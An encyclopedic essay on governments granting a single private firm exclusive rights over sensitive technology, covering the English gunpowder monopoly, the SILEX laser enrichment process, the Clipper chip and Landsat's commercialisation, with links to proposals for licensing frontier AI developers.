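# Government licensing of sensitive technology to a single private firm

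## What governments grant when they license one firm

Governments have sometimes given one private company the sole or privileged right to develop, make, operate or sell a technology that they considered dangerous or strategically important. The English crown did this with gunpowder in 1588. Officials have argued that one firm may keep a secret better than several, that investors may stay away unless the government protects them from rivals, and that some systems may work best with a single operator. A government may also want to keep a technology in the hands of its own nationals, or want a private firm to carry out a public duty. The same arguments now appear in proposals to let only one organisation in a country or alliance train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

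Much depends on what exactly the government hands over. "Licensing", the usual word for it, covers arrangements with very different effects.

### Sensitive technology

A sensitive technology is one whose spread a government restricts because of its military, security or strategic uses. The set of sensitive technologies therefore changes as governments change their restrictions. Saltpetre, the nitrate that makes up most of gunpowder, was sensitive in Tudor and Stuart England, where the crown banned its export except by special licence (Morris 2000, *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage and Gunpowder*). When Elizabeth I came to the throne in 1558, as much as 90 per cent of the country's supply came from abroad, according to a review of David Cressy's history *Saltpeter*.

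The United States identifies some of its sensitive technology through the patent office. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) describes the procedure at the time. Examiners looked for applications whose publication "might" damage national security and showed them to the defence agencies. If an agency concluded that publication would cause such damage, the Commissioner of Patents imposed a secrecy order. The Department of Defense supplied lists to guide the examiners, and the secret version of one of them, the Militarily Critical Technologies List, ran to about 500 pages in 1986. Congress set a stricter rule for information about nuclear weapons, which the law calls Restricted Data. It is secret from the moment somebody creates it and stays secret unless the government declassifies it.

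Restricting a technology and choosing a single firm to hold it are separate decisions. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten tools that existing US law gave the government for influencing AI on national security grounds, from research funding and export controls to secrecy orders. None of them consists of giving the technology to one company.

### The forms a grant can take

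Under an exclusive licence, the grantor gives rights to one firm and agrees not to give the same rights to anyone else. The most familiar examples involve patents. Under the United States Code's *Licensing federally owned inventions* (2019), a federal laboratory that invents a new sensor, for example, may license the patent to a single manufacturer if, among other conditions, the firm needs that protection as an incentive to invest. The manufacturer can then stop commercial rivals from using the invention, but the government always keeps the right to use it for free or to have someone else use it on its behalf.

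A statutory charter is a law that creates or names one company and assigns it a task or a market. Congress passed one in 1962 for COMSAT, which was to run the American part of an international satellite system. A charter may also promise to keep other companies out, though sometimes this is hardly necessary because the task leaves little room for a second company.

Under a sole-source contract, the government buys from one supplier without holding a competition. Morris uses the accounts of the Ordnance Office to reconstruct an early agreement of a similar kind. In 1588, George Evelyn, John Evelyn and Richard Hill undertook to supply the crown with 16,000 pounds of gunpowder a month at 8 pence a pound. Such a contract does not by itself bar anyone from the trade, since rival makers can look for other customers. But the government may be the only major customer for weapons, in which case losing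 the contract can put a rival out of business as surely as a legal ban would.

An export or access permit lets a named firm do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as shipping a product abroad or sharing restricted information. One type of US secrecy order was for applicants who had no security agreement with the Department of Defense. It required an inventor to get specific permission from the patent office before disclosing the invention to anyone else. The inventor requested permission by petition, and approval covered only that inventor.

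### Permission and exclusion

A driving licence permits its holder to drive and does not affect the next applicant's chances of getting one. An exclusive patent licence keeps competitors out but does not authorise its holder to operate. A firm with exclusive rights to a reactor design, for example, still needs a permit to build the reactor. Because people call both "licensing", a proposal that a government should license AI developers is ambiguous. It could mean letting dozens of developers work under common safety rules, or excluding all but one.

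A qualifying licence is a permission open to every applicant that meets set requirements, with no fixed number of holders. Some licences fall between this and an exclusive licence, including the one required by the *Importing, etc., of Gunpowder, etc. Act 1685*. The act made it an offence to import gunpowder or arms as merchandise without the king's licence, with a penalty of losing the goods and paying three times their value. It also voided any royal grant for the *sole* making or importing of them. The king could therefore control who imported powder but could not give anyone a monopoly. His licence was not a qualifying licence, because the act set no requirements that would entitle an importer to approval. The act also punished anyone who obtained a licence to import for profit, except to fill the public stores.

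The risk of discretionary permits is that officials can create an exclusive right in practice, without having to justify it, by approving one firm and never approving a second. The text of the law would be the same whether or not this happened, so the only way to find out is to check which firms applied and which were approved. This applies to the 2026 US controls on frontier models (the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) as much as it did to gunpowder.

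High costs or scarce skills can also leave a market with one seller even when no law keeps others out, which is called a de facto monopoly. English gunpowder making later moved some way in that direction. According to *Gunpowder Manufacturers and the Office of Ordnance*, the number of manufacturers remained comparatively small long after anyone could lawfully make gunpowder, because the work was so complex. The trade still had a few makers, so it was not a monopoly, but it shows why repealing a grant may fail to bring in competitors.

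Nationalisation differs from an exclusive licence in that the government takes ownership, so there is no licensee to regulate. A licensed firm keeps its owners and profits, and the government controls it through the terms of the licence, general laws and the power to withdraw the grant. Governments have also combined public and private roles. In 1635 Charles I's government made itself the only seller of gunpowder in England, while private mills went on making it under contract.

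### The crown's monopolies and the statute of 1624

English kings had long used privileges to attract foreign skills. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Statute of Monopolies 1624*, cites the letters of protection that Edward III issued to a Flemish weaver named John Kempe in 1331. Under Elizabeth I such grants became monopolistic, and she used them to raise revenue and reward favourites as well as to encourage industry. In 1598 she gave Edward Darcy the sole right to import, make and sell playing cards for 21 years. The judges in *Darcy v. Allen* (1603) held that grant void, though they did not strike down monopolies in general. James I apologised for Elizabeth's excesses and suspended the existing grants pending review, but then issued new ones.

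Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies in 1624, though many catalogues date it 1623 because acts then took the date on which the session opened and the legal year began in March. The text reproduced in IPMall's *English Statute of Monopolies of 1623* voids all grants for the "sole buying, selling, making, working, or using of anything" in the realm. Anyone whom a monopolist obstructed could sue for three times the damage and double costs. Even here, the drafters mixed the two senses of "licence", because the sentence that voided monopolies also condemned licences to do things that a statute prohibited, which gave permission without excluding anyone.

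The crown could still grant the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture the sole right to work it for up to 14 years, so long as the patent did not harm the state by raising prices at home or hurting trade. Deazley warns against treating this as the beginning of modern patent law, since the statute mostly restated what the common-law courts had worked out over the previous two decades.

Parliament also exempted grants for printing, digging or making saltpetre, making gunpowder, and casting ordnance (cannon) and shot. These grants did not have to involve an invention, and the 14-year limit and the proviso about prices did not apply to them. Without the exemption, gunpowder could not have qualified because, as Morris points out, it was already an established trade, and the legal case for a monopoly rested on bringing in something new.

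### Four questions, and the gunpowder exception

Because the legal label on a grant is such a poor guide to its effect, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

- What does the government grant?
- Whom does the grant exclude?
- What reason does the government give?
- What terms bind the firm?

The statute's exception only preserved the king's power to choose a firm. The firm's rights came from a separate patent and contract. From 1588 the holder of the gunpowder patent had the sole right to make powder in England. The holder supplied the crown first and could sell the surplus to private buyers at prices the crown set. The Evelyn family held the patent until 1607, when James I gave it to the Earl of Worcester, a privy councillor who probably left the work to the Evelyns and kept a penny or two on each pound of powder. By 1621 the Evelyns had the patent back in their own name. A month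 or two after Parliament passed the statute, the crown renewed their contract for three years, at 48,000 pounds of powder a month.

The monopoly excluded other English gunpowder makers. Historians know of some of them, such as a group in Bristol, mainly because officials shut them down. Even the East India Company, which had begun making powder for its own ships, faced attempts from 1626 onward to stop it. Early in 1637 the crown also prohibited imports, which left buyers with no other supplier.

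The reason for the exception is unclear. Deazley says Parliament did not want to interfere with the way the crown managed the defence of the realm, and Morris infers much the same from the list of exempt trades. But when Secretary Coke, one of Charles I's ministers, defended the monopoly in 1625, he argued largely about supply and cost. He said that householders would let only the king's own saltpetremen dig up their cellars, and that with more buyers the price of saltpetre would rise, the deposits would run down, the quality of the powder would fall, and the king would end up poorer.

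Cheap powder in the royal magazines is a security aim of a sort, so the two explanations need not conflict. But the crown's next steps are hard to reconcile with either. Once it had taken over sales, it paid the makers 7½ pence a pound and from 1637 charged the public 18, a profit of 140 per cent on cost. Morris argues that it cannot have been trying to keep powder from its enemies either, because it sold to retailers who could resell to anyone at home. Parliament accepted the exception on grounds of "defence", but by the 1630s the crown seems to have used it mainly to raise revenue.

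The terms fixed a quantity, a price and monthly delivery. The arrangement worked well for a while. The Evelyns delivered 320,000 pounds in 1597 against a contracted 192,000, and when they renewed in 1599 the price fell from 8 pence to 7. The arrangement nearly collapsed under Charles I. According to figures Morris took from the Ordnance Office's books, the Evelyns supplied only about 27 per cent of the contracted amount from 1625 through 1635, and nothing in 1631 and 1633.

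The crown bore much of the blame for the shortfall in the Evelyns' powder deliveries. Between 1621 and 1625 it received powder worth £21,126 and paid £12,100. The contract allowed the Evelyns to sell elsewhere if the crown did not pay, and they reported selling some 1.46 million pounds of powder under that provision. They also blamed the saltpetremen for failing to deliver, and a royal commission found that the Evelyns had supplied powder in proportion to the saltpetre they received. The contract's written terms were strict enough, but the crown had no other English supplier. In 1628 it bought Dutch powder that one officer, Captain John Heydon, considered worse and twice as expensive.

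Parliament ended the monopoly in 1641 with the *Gunpowder Act 1640*, which let any subject make and sell powder and opened the trade to imports. In the preamble, members used the security argument against the monopoly. They held that it had raised prices excessively, put powder works out of business and left the kingdom "very much weakened", with merchant ships falling to pirates. These were the claims of the monopoly's opponents, and ships fall to pirates for other reasons too, but the crown's own records document the shortages and the prices. Trade eventually solved the saltpetre problem, which outlasted the monopoly. Charles I had struggled to reach a target of 288 tons a year, according to the review of Cressy's *Saltpeter*. Under Charles II, the East India Company's imports from India passed 1,000 tons in several years.

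## The claim that fewer firms keep secrets better

The recipe for gunpowder was no secret in 1588, so the English crown had no reason to argue that one maker would guard it better than ten. Governments that control newer technologies often do have something to hide, and this can be a reason to deal with a single firm. The argument has three premises:

1. Every additional holder of a secret is another chance of a leak.
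2. A leak would do serious harm, and nobody could undo it.
3. A government can vet and guard one firm more closely than several.

If all three hold, the government should share the secret with as few firms as can do the work, which may mean only one.

### The arithmetic of leaks

A short formula expresses the first premise. Suppose that n firms hold the same secret and that each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, so that one firm's leak does not change the chances of another's. Each firm keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one firm leaks is therefore:

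1 − (1 − p)^n

The figures below are invented to illustrate how the formula behaves. The last column assumes the yearly risk stays the same for a decade.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk per holder | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five holders | 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| One holder | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| One holder, larger or under heavier attack | 10% | 10% | 65% |

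If each firm has the same 2 per cent yearly risk of a leak, cutting the number of holders from five to one removes almost four-fifths of the total risk. The sole holder's own risk would have to rise nearly fivefold, to almost 10 per cent, to cancel that gain. It might rise because one firm would employ all the staff and contractors whom five would have shared, or because foreign spies could concentrate on one target. Closer guarding might lower it instead.

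The formula can also exaggerate the benefit. If all five firms rely on the same software, a thief who breaks into one may be able to break into the rest. Leaks would then tend to happen together, and in the extreme case the chance of at least one would be 2 per cent, the same as with a single firm. The number of holders is also hard to determine, because a licensee rarely holds a secret alone. If a government agency and a contractor hold it too, each with a 2 per cent risk, the comparison is between seven holders and three, and the chance of a leak is about 13 per cent against 6. This applies equally to an engineer's drawings and to the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it up), which a thief could copy and run.

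Uranium enrichment strongly supports the second premise, because a country that can enrich uranium for reactors can use the same methods to enrich it for bombs. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the Netherlands, where the enrichment company URENCO operated, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, notes that members of the US House of Representatives mentioned the theft in a 2010 letter to the commission. Khan worked for a subcontractor, however, and limiting the number of companies that own a design does little to keep it secret if each of them shows it to suppliers.

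### Restricted Data and a private invention

Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing a laser method of enriching uranium in 1992. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits to release energy in a reactor, and most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. Commercial plants today raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The SILEX process (short for "separation of isotopes by laser excitation") uses lasers tuned to specific frequencies to excite the gas molecules that contain uranium-235, so that they can be separated from the rest.

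The US government treats parts of this process as Restricted Data. Congress created that category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the wartime Manhattan Project's tight controls on atomic information, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts. Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order and covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act applies no matter who holds the information, and it covers the production of material for nuclear weapons as well as their design. In Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists gave the example of a citizen who thinks up a bomb design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

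The law also requires anyone in the United States who makes a discovery useful for producing nuclear material to report it to the Department of Energy, unless they have filed a patent application. The department then tells them which parts, if any, to protect as secret.

In June 2001, the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of SILEX. Under a 1998 rule, only the secretary or deputy secretary could classify privately generated information, and the department had to tell the public when they did. The owners did not contest the decision. Aftergood considered such classification a highly unusual restriction on free speech and noted that no court had ruled on whether the Constitution allows it.

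*A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007) called SILEX the only known case of its kind, but the Federation of American Scientists later published a correction. The head of the Department of Energy's classification office knew of at least one other private enrichment technology that the government had classified, and his predecessor remembered secret laser-fusion work at a company called KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

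Classification limited who could learn the details of SILEX, but Silex Systems itself chose which firm would develop it. In 1996 it sold the rights to evaluate and develop the process to USEC, a US enrichment company then owned by the federal government. After USEC dropped out, Silex agreed to give General Electric exclusive rights to develop and commercialise the technology, and GE (2006) announced that the US government had given the authorisations the deal required. GE was to fund development and pay Silex on reaching milestones, with royalties later. It put the project into a new company, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), in which Hitachi and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco took shares.

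So there has been only one licensee at a time, but the licensee has changed. GE and Hitachi announced in 2016 that they wanted to leave, citing changed priorities and a poor market. At the end of 2020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* described GLE as shutting down and preparing its materials for storage or disposal. Silex and Cameco rescued the company early in 2021 and now own 51 and 49 per cent of it. Over 25 years, five companies have owned the process, held rights to it or held a stake in the licensee. Some may never have seen the classified parts, since a shareholder does not need to. But engineers still know a process after their employer sells the rights, so an exclusive licence does not reduce the number of people who already know the secret.

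### What the physicists objected to

The main public dispute about SILEX concerned a danger that guarding GLE would not remove. In 2009 eight scientists and policy experts wrote to the NRC that laser plants would be very hard to detect, and that their spread could leave international inspectors unable to confirm that a country had no hidden enrichment. The American Physical Society, the association of US physicists, followed with a formal petition. It asked the NRC to make every company that wanted to build an enrichment plant, or a plant for reprocessing spent fuel, assess how the project might help weapons spread. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society* (2010) sets out three questions that the society feared the existing review would miss:

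- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without detection?
- Does the technology need unique components that inspectors could track?

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that if GLE succeeded commercially, other countries would want their own version and Washington would find it harder to object. He was speaking to the journalist Elaine Grossman, whose 2010 article the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2011) sent to the State Department with its own letters of protest. More than a dozen countries had worked on laser enrichment for decades without mastering it on an industrial scale. If GLE's first plant, planned for North Carolina, succeeded, those countries would learn that the effort was worthwhile, even if no drawings left the site.

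This is a serious gap in the secrecy argument, because the leak formula counts only the ways a secret can escape from those who hold it and leaves out rediscovery by others, which a successful product can encourage. But the long record of failure abroad suggests that the engineering details are valuable. In Grid's *Russia’s war in Ukraine is boosting laser enrichment of uranium* (2022), the physicist Ryan Snyder expected knowledge of the technology to leak worldwide if development went ahead. He also thought the announcements about SILEX were more a symptom of the problem than its cause, since the principle was already public.

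The NRC licensed the North Carolina plant in September 2012, while the petition was still pending, and rejected the petition the following year. It had received 2,389 public responses, most of them identical e-mails supporting the petition. The NRC argued mainly that a company could not write a useful assessment because it lacked access to intelligence. It also said that proliferation policy belonged to the president, Congress and the State Department, and that the executive branch had already assessed SILEX before a 1999 agreement with Australia that allowed the technology into the United States.

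The commission also doubted that a laser plant would be hard to find. GLE's plant would need nearly 100 acres, and its main building would cover about 600,000 square feet, with sections some 160 feet high. It would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant and be only a third to a half smaller. But these figures are for a factory built to supply power stations. A country that wanted material for a few bombs would need far less capacity, so the figures do not show whether inspectors would find a small secret plant.

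The appeal to the 1999 assessment is stronger, since the government knows more about foreign weapons programmes than GE does. But the assessment was never made public. The lawyers' committee understood that the assessment had found a significant danger if the technology spread widely, but had discounted it because SILEX would probably fail commercially. If so, a licence for a commercial plant called for a new assessment. The NRC responded to Acton's point about encouraging other countries only by saying that it does not consider whether a licence might show that a technology works.

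Some commissioners were less satisfied than the decision suggests. The Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews* reports that the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, thought the current system was strong but wanted a more comprehensive strategy for judging new technologies. *Staff Requirements*, the order approving the rejection, signed by Bavol (2013), required the staff to review the rules periodically with unfamiliar enrichment methods in mind.

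The NRC had a stronger case about theft. Its staff inspect all enrichment licensees and their contractors each year for compliance with the secrecy rules, and the Department of Energy certifies their classified computer networks. Companies must restrict secret information to people who have clearance and need it for their work. This is the close supervision described in the third premise, but the NRC applies it to every enrichment licensee. A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors could spend more time on one firm than on five, but the NRC did not say that it was short of inspectors or that a second laser company would be harder to guard.

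Outsiders also cannot judge how well GLE has kept the secret. In 2011 the lawyers' committee had heard that NRC staff had issued a violation notice over the North Carolina project, but it could not find out whether the violation was related to protecting the technology. It expected the details to be in a classified attachment.

### SILEX in 2026

GLE never built the North Carolina plant and gave up the licence in January 2021. On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed it to build and run a different plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which would recover usable uranium from depleted material left by an old government enrichment works. According to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026), the plant would cost $1.76 billion and start production by 2030, and Cameco would buy everything it enriched. The environmental group Kentucky Resources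 Council and several residents had sued to stop the review, but the court dismissed the case. GLE, the exclusive licensee of SILEX, has yet to make its final investment decision, and the technology still has no commercial plant.

The NRC's permit is close to a qualifying licence, and GLE's exclusive position comes from its contract with Silex. The government has been encouraging other enrichment companies. *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy has provided billions of dollars for projects by General Matter, American Centrifuge Operating and Orano, and some funding for GLE. General Matter wants to build in Paducah too.

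A second American laser enrichment company, LIS Technologies in Tennessee, is developing a process that Jeffery Eerkens invented in the 1970s and that uses a simpler type of laser, according to R&D World's *New uranium enrichment method could solve the scaling problem*. In practice, the United States has not treated secrecy as a reason to keep laser enrichment in one company. It classifies the sensitive parts, supervises whoever holds them, and allows more than one firm to develop the technology.

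### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration came closer to the secrecy argument with Clipper, an encryption chip announced in April 1993. The chip would scramble telephone calls to protect them from eavesdroppers. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy, with each half held by a different agency. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves and unscramble the calls.

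The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, designed the encryption method, Skipjack, and classified it. One company, Mykotronx of Torrance, California, had authority to program the chips and sell them to equipment makers, though the White House said it might license others later.

Officials wanted to give the public strong encryption without losing the ability to tap calls. They kept the Skipjack algorithm secret mainly to preserve that ability. If the design became public, anyone could build compatible equipment with the same strong encryption but no key for the police. Using a single chip maker under government supervision was a way to ensure that police had a key to every device.

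Potential buyers had to take the quality of Skipjack, a secret encryption method, on trust, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it. Their interim report, *SKIPJACK Review* (1993), found no significant risk that anyone would break the method by a shortcut. It also found that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. The reviewers examined the encryption method first and left the rest of the system for a later report.

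*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a flaw in the rest of the system. At the start of each exchange, a chip sent a block of data from which the police could work out the key. The receiving chip would unscramble the exchange only if this block passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could generate random blocks until one passed. The receiving chip would then accept the exchange, but the police could not work out the key from the block.

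This took about 42 minutes on average on the NSA-supplied prototype card that Blaze tested, which was too slow for most phone calls but bearable for e-mail. The flaw defeated the one feature that the government had classified the design to protect, though it did not expose anyone's messages to eavesdroppers.

Clipper failed in the market as well. Few buyers outside the government wanted it, foreign customers had little reason to buy a chip whose keys US agencies held, and other encryption software was available that didn't give agencies the keys. Privacy groups had also opposed the plan from the start, so Blaze's discovery does not fully explain its failure. The government declassified Skipjack in 1998. Outside cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full version, which suggests that the five reviewers had judged it fairly well.

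The arrangement seems to have prevented leaks, since nobody published Skipjack before the government did. But Clipper still failed, because the secrecy served a wiretapping system that users could evade and few people wanted to buy.

### Who is left to find faults

Clipper supports an old objection to secrecy, that hiding a design also hides it from people who would find its faults. Having more holders raises the chance that someone finds a fault, just as it raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each holder has a 20 per cent chance (again an invented figure) of finding a particular fault in a year. The chance that at least one of five independent holders finds it is then 67 per cent. The extra holders help only if they report what they find, and rival firms may prefer to keep quiet.

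A government can get some of this help without giving up the secret. Blaze never saw the design of Skipjack and needed only a working device and the freedom to experiment with it. Officials could also have cleared more reviewers, or asked the first five to examine the whole system before the launch. Clipper is therefore better evidence against a narrow review than against classification itself. It is also evidence against relying on one firm and its government sponsor to check their own work.

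For uranium enrichment the reply is weaker. If SILEX turns out to be inefficient, its owners will bear most of the cost, and NRC staff with clearances can check the plant's safety. Publishing the engineering details would mainly help people who wanted to copy the process. But the public debate did suffer from the lack of one fact: whether SILEX could produce weapons-grade uranium at all. Acton said in 2010 that outsiders did not know, and that he would worry less if SILEX did this poorly. The government's 1999 assessment may have contained an answer, but the State Department would not release even a summary.

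## Exclusive rights as an inducement to invest

General Electric agreed to pay for the development of Silex Systems' laser enrichment technology in return for exclusive rights to it. Governments make similar deals for technology they own. A federal laboratory may have a working prototype but no money or staff to turn it into a product. A company could do that work but may refuse if rivals can copy the result without sharing the expense.

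In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why inventions often run into this problem. An invention is essentially information, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it and compete with the seller. A company that keeps an invention to itself still reveals part of it by using it, and its engineers take what they know to their next jobs. Selling a secret is difficult because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents help, but Arrow thought no law could turn something so intangible fully into property.

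### When exclusivity changes the decision

Suppose a company can develop a government invention at a cost of 100 (all figures here are hypothetical). As the only seller, it would earn 150 before subtracting that cost. If a rival copied the product for free, each would earn 60. The company would gain 50 without a rival and lose 40 with one, so it invests only if the government keeps the rival out. If development cost 50 instead, the company would gain 10 even with a rival, and the exclusive licence would be unnecessary.

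| Development cost | Developer's gain as sole seller | Developer's gain with one rival | What it takes to get the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 10 | Open access |
| 100 | 50 | −40 | An exclusive licence |
| 170 | −20 | −110 | An exclusive licence and a subsidy of at least 20 |

Exclusivity therefore changes a firm's decision to invest only when development costs between 60 and 150. Below that range, the firm would invest anyway, so customers face a monopoly for no benefit. Above it, the government must add money or give up the project.

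Officials rarely know the true cost. A company that could do the work for 50 would gain 100 with an exclusive licence and 10 without one, so it has a strong reason to claim that the cost is 100. If the project has only an even chance of working, the sole seller's expected earnings drop from 150 to 75, and a company that had to spend 100 would probably turn down the exclusive licence.

### One coordinator or several rivals

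The law professor Edmund Kitch made a broader case for exclusive rights in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*. He focused mainly on the period between an invention and a useful product. He called an opportunity to develop a known technical possibility a "prospect". If several firms work on the same prospect in secret, one may explore it thoroughly, fail and leave, and the next may repeat the same failed experiments. A single owner can plan the search, bring in firms with the right skills and tell each what the others have found.

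Kitch compared this to mining claims in the American West. A prospector who found ore at the surface got the sole right to dig there, before anyone knew whether the ore was worth digging. Similarly, inventors often file patents long before they have anything to sell. Kitch's examples include xerography, which had its first patentable invention in 1937 and a commercial product in 1950, and television, for which the dates were 1905 and 1940. These examples show that development can take a long time, but they don't show that one owner would complete it faster than several would. His theory supports exclusive licences for government inventions that still need development. As a safeguard, though, the mining system took away the claim of any miner who failed to do a set amount of work each year.

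Arrow had already given a reason to doubt that a monopolist would work very hard at improvement, because it makes a profit before the invention and the new profit partly replaces the old. If a product costs 6 a unit to make and the number of units people buy is 10 minus the price, a monopolist does best by selling 2 units at a price of 8, for a profit of 4. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 4, the monopolist does best by selling 3 units at 7, for a profit of 9, so the invention is worth 5 to it.

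In a competitive industry the price would be 6 and people would buy 4 units. An inventor could charge manufacturers a royalty of up to 2 a unit, the amount the invention saves them, and collect up to 8. Arrow showed that, copying aside, an inventor in a competitive industry always has a stronger incentive than a monopolist to develop an invention that lowers costs. He conceded that a monopolist might lose less to copying. The result also doesn't hold for every new product. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one can have more reason to innovate than a firm facing a rival that sells the old one, provided the new product is better.

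The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Arrow's inventor collects royalties, which requires an exclusive right to the invention. But a monopoly over the whole industry, which keeps out people with better ideas, weakens the incentive. A government that accepted both arguments would license one invention exclusively and leave everyone free to compete with something better. This is harder with a sensitive technology, because secrecy rules may stop other firms from working on the alternatives.

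Senator Russell Long of Louisiana doubted that companies needed exclusivity. In the Federal Bar Journal's *Symposium on Government Contract Patent Policy* (1961), Long gave the example of frozen orange juice concentrate, which the Department of Agriculture and the Florida Citrus Commission had each spent about $70,000 to develop. Industry adopted it without exclusive rights. At least four vaccine makers applied for licences as soon as the Public Health Service cleared a new oral polio vaccine for manufacture.

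Patent lawyers replied that businesses used few of the Department of Defense's patents. Long answered that the department kept only the inventions its contractors had already turned down, which seems a fair reading of the statistic. But his own examples are favourable to his case, because public bodies had paid for much of the development or customers were obviously waiting. The remaining private cost was therefore probably low enough for companies to accept competition.

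### The legal test for federal inventions

Congress tried to separate these situations in section 209 of the patent title of the United States Code. An agency may grant exclusive rights to a federal invention only if exclusivity is a "reasonable and necessary incentive" to invest in the invention or otherwise get it into use, and the exclusivity can be no broader than that purpose requires. For example, an agency might grant one firm the sole right to use a sensor in medical equipment and leave industrial uses open. The agency must also find that the licence will not tend to reduce competition substantially.

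The applicant must submit a development or marketing plan and commit to bringing the invention into practical use within a reasonable time. If it wants to sell in the United States, it must normally agree to manufacture substantially there. Small businesses get first preference if they are at least as likely to succeed as other applicants. Before granting the licence, the agency gives the public at least 15 days' notice and considers any comments. It can later end the licence if the firm neglects its plan, breaks its manufacturing commitment or violates antitrust law in carrying out the agreement. Mining law similarly took claims away from miners who left them idle.

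The most important comparison is between exclusive and non-exclusive licensing, and the regulations have at times required agencies to make it. Under the 2002 version of the Department of Commerce's *Exclusive and partially exclusive licenses*, an agency could grant an exclusive licence only after finding that non-exclusive licences had not brought the invention into practical use, or were unlikely to do so quickly. The eCFR's *Exclusive, co-exclusive, and partially exclusive licenses*, the version in force in July 2026, also covers co-exclusive licences, which let an agency choose a few firms instead of one. When NIST (2023), the federal standards institute, revised the rules, it left open whether high prices alone could justify march-in rights, a separate power to make the owner of a federally funded invention license it to others.

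Much of an agency's evidence about the need for exclusivity comes from the firm that wants it, and outsiders can't check the firm's figures because the law keeps its plan confidential. The public notice partly makes up for this, because a rival's offer to develop the invention under a non-exclusive licence is good evidence that exclusivity is unnecessary. But Congress waived the notice requirement for inventions that come out of cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and outside partners.

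### Landsat and EOSAT

Congress passed a separate law, the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*, to move Landsat into private hands. Landsat is the government's series of satellites that record images of the Earth's land surface. NASA launched the first in 1972, and the US Geological Survey sold the images for roughly what it cost to copy them. One version of the bill, *A Bill to Establish a System to Promote the Use of Land Remote-Sensing Satellite Data*, contained a finding that private firms were best suited to develop the market, and called for as much competition and as little subsidy as practicable. But its drafters were unsure that private firms would build a complete system on their own.

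In 1985 the government handed the Landsat programme to the Earth Observation Satellite Company (EOSAT). According to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the contract gave EOSAT the right to set prices for images from Landsats 1 to 6. The government would keep subsidising the system until income from images and foreign receiving stations exceeded costs. Taxpayers had already paid for the first five satellites, so nobody needed an inducement to create those images. The right to sell them was a way to help pay for operations and new satellites.

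Prices had begun to rise before EOSAT took over. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which managed Landsat in the early 1980s, raised them in preparation for commercial operation. Draeger, Holm and colleagues (1997), in *The Availability of Landsat Data*, give these figures for US sales:

| Year | Who set prices | Photographic items sold | Average price | Digital tapes sold | Average price |
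|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Geological Survey | 134,482 | $15 | 2,982 | $200 |
| 1984 | NOAA | 34,964 | $60 | 5,042 | $500 |
| 1986 | EOSAT | 19,061 | $125 | 7,808 | $1,000 |
| 1989 | EOSAT | 3,623 | $150 | 9,103 | $1,000 |

Sales of photographic images fell by 97 per cent over the decade, mostly before EOSAT was in charge. Tape sales tripled although their price rose fivefold, so price can't explain the whole change. Some customers were switching from photographs to digital data. But the new prices did drive people away. Universities bought more than 25,000 photographic images and 270 tapes for $177,000 in 1976. In 1988 they spent $330,000 on about 400 images and 380 tapes. By the late 1980s the main buyers were a few government agencies and some large commercial users, and the directors of remote-sensing centres in Indonesia and Pakistan were complaining about the cost.

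The higher prices raised US sales revenue from $2.2 million in 1979 to $14.6 million in 1991, but NOAA had expected such increases to produce $30 million to $40 million a year. EOSAT blamed some of its lost sales on government-subsidised foreign systems, such as the French SPOT satellites. Revenue covered only a fraction of the programme's costs, so Landsat belongs in the bottom row of the table of invented costs, where a firm cannot recover the cost of the whole system even with exclusive rights.

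Congress reversed the policy in 1992. It found in the new law that full commercialisation "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future", but kept it as a long-term goal. Everyone would pay the same price for Landsat 7 images, and no more than the cost of filling the order. In the meantime, EOSAT agreed to keep running Landsats 4 and 5 at no cost to the government. It sold recent images from the satellites' newer sensor to the public for $4,400 each, while the Geological Survey sold those more than ten years old for $425. Sales could evidently support satellites already in orbit, but nobody expected them to pay for replacements.

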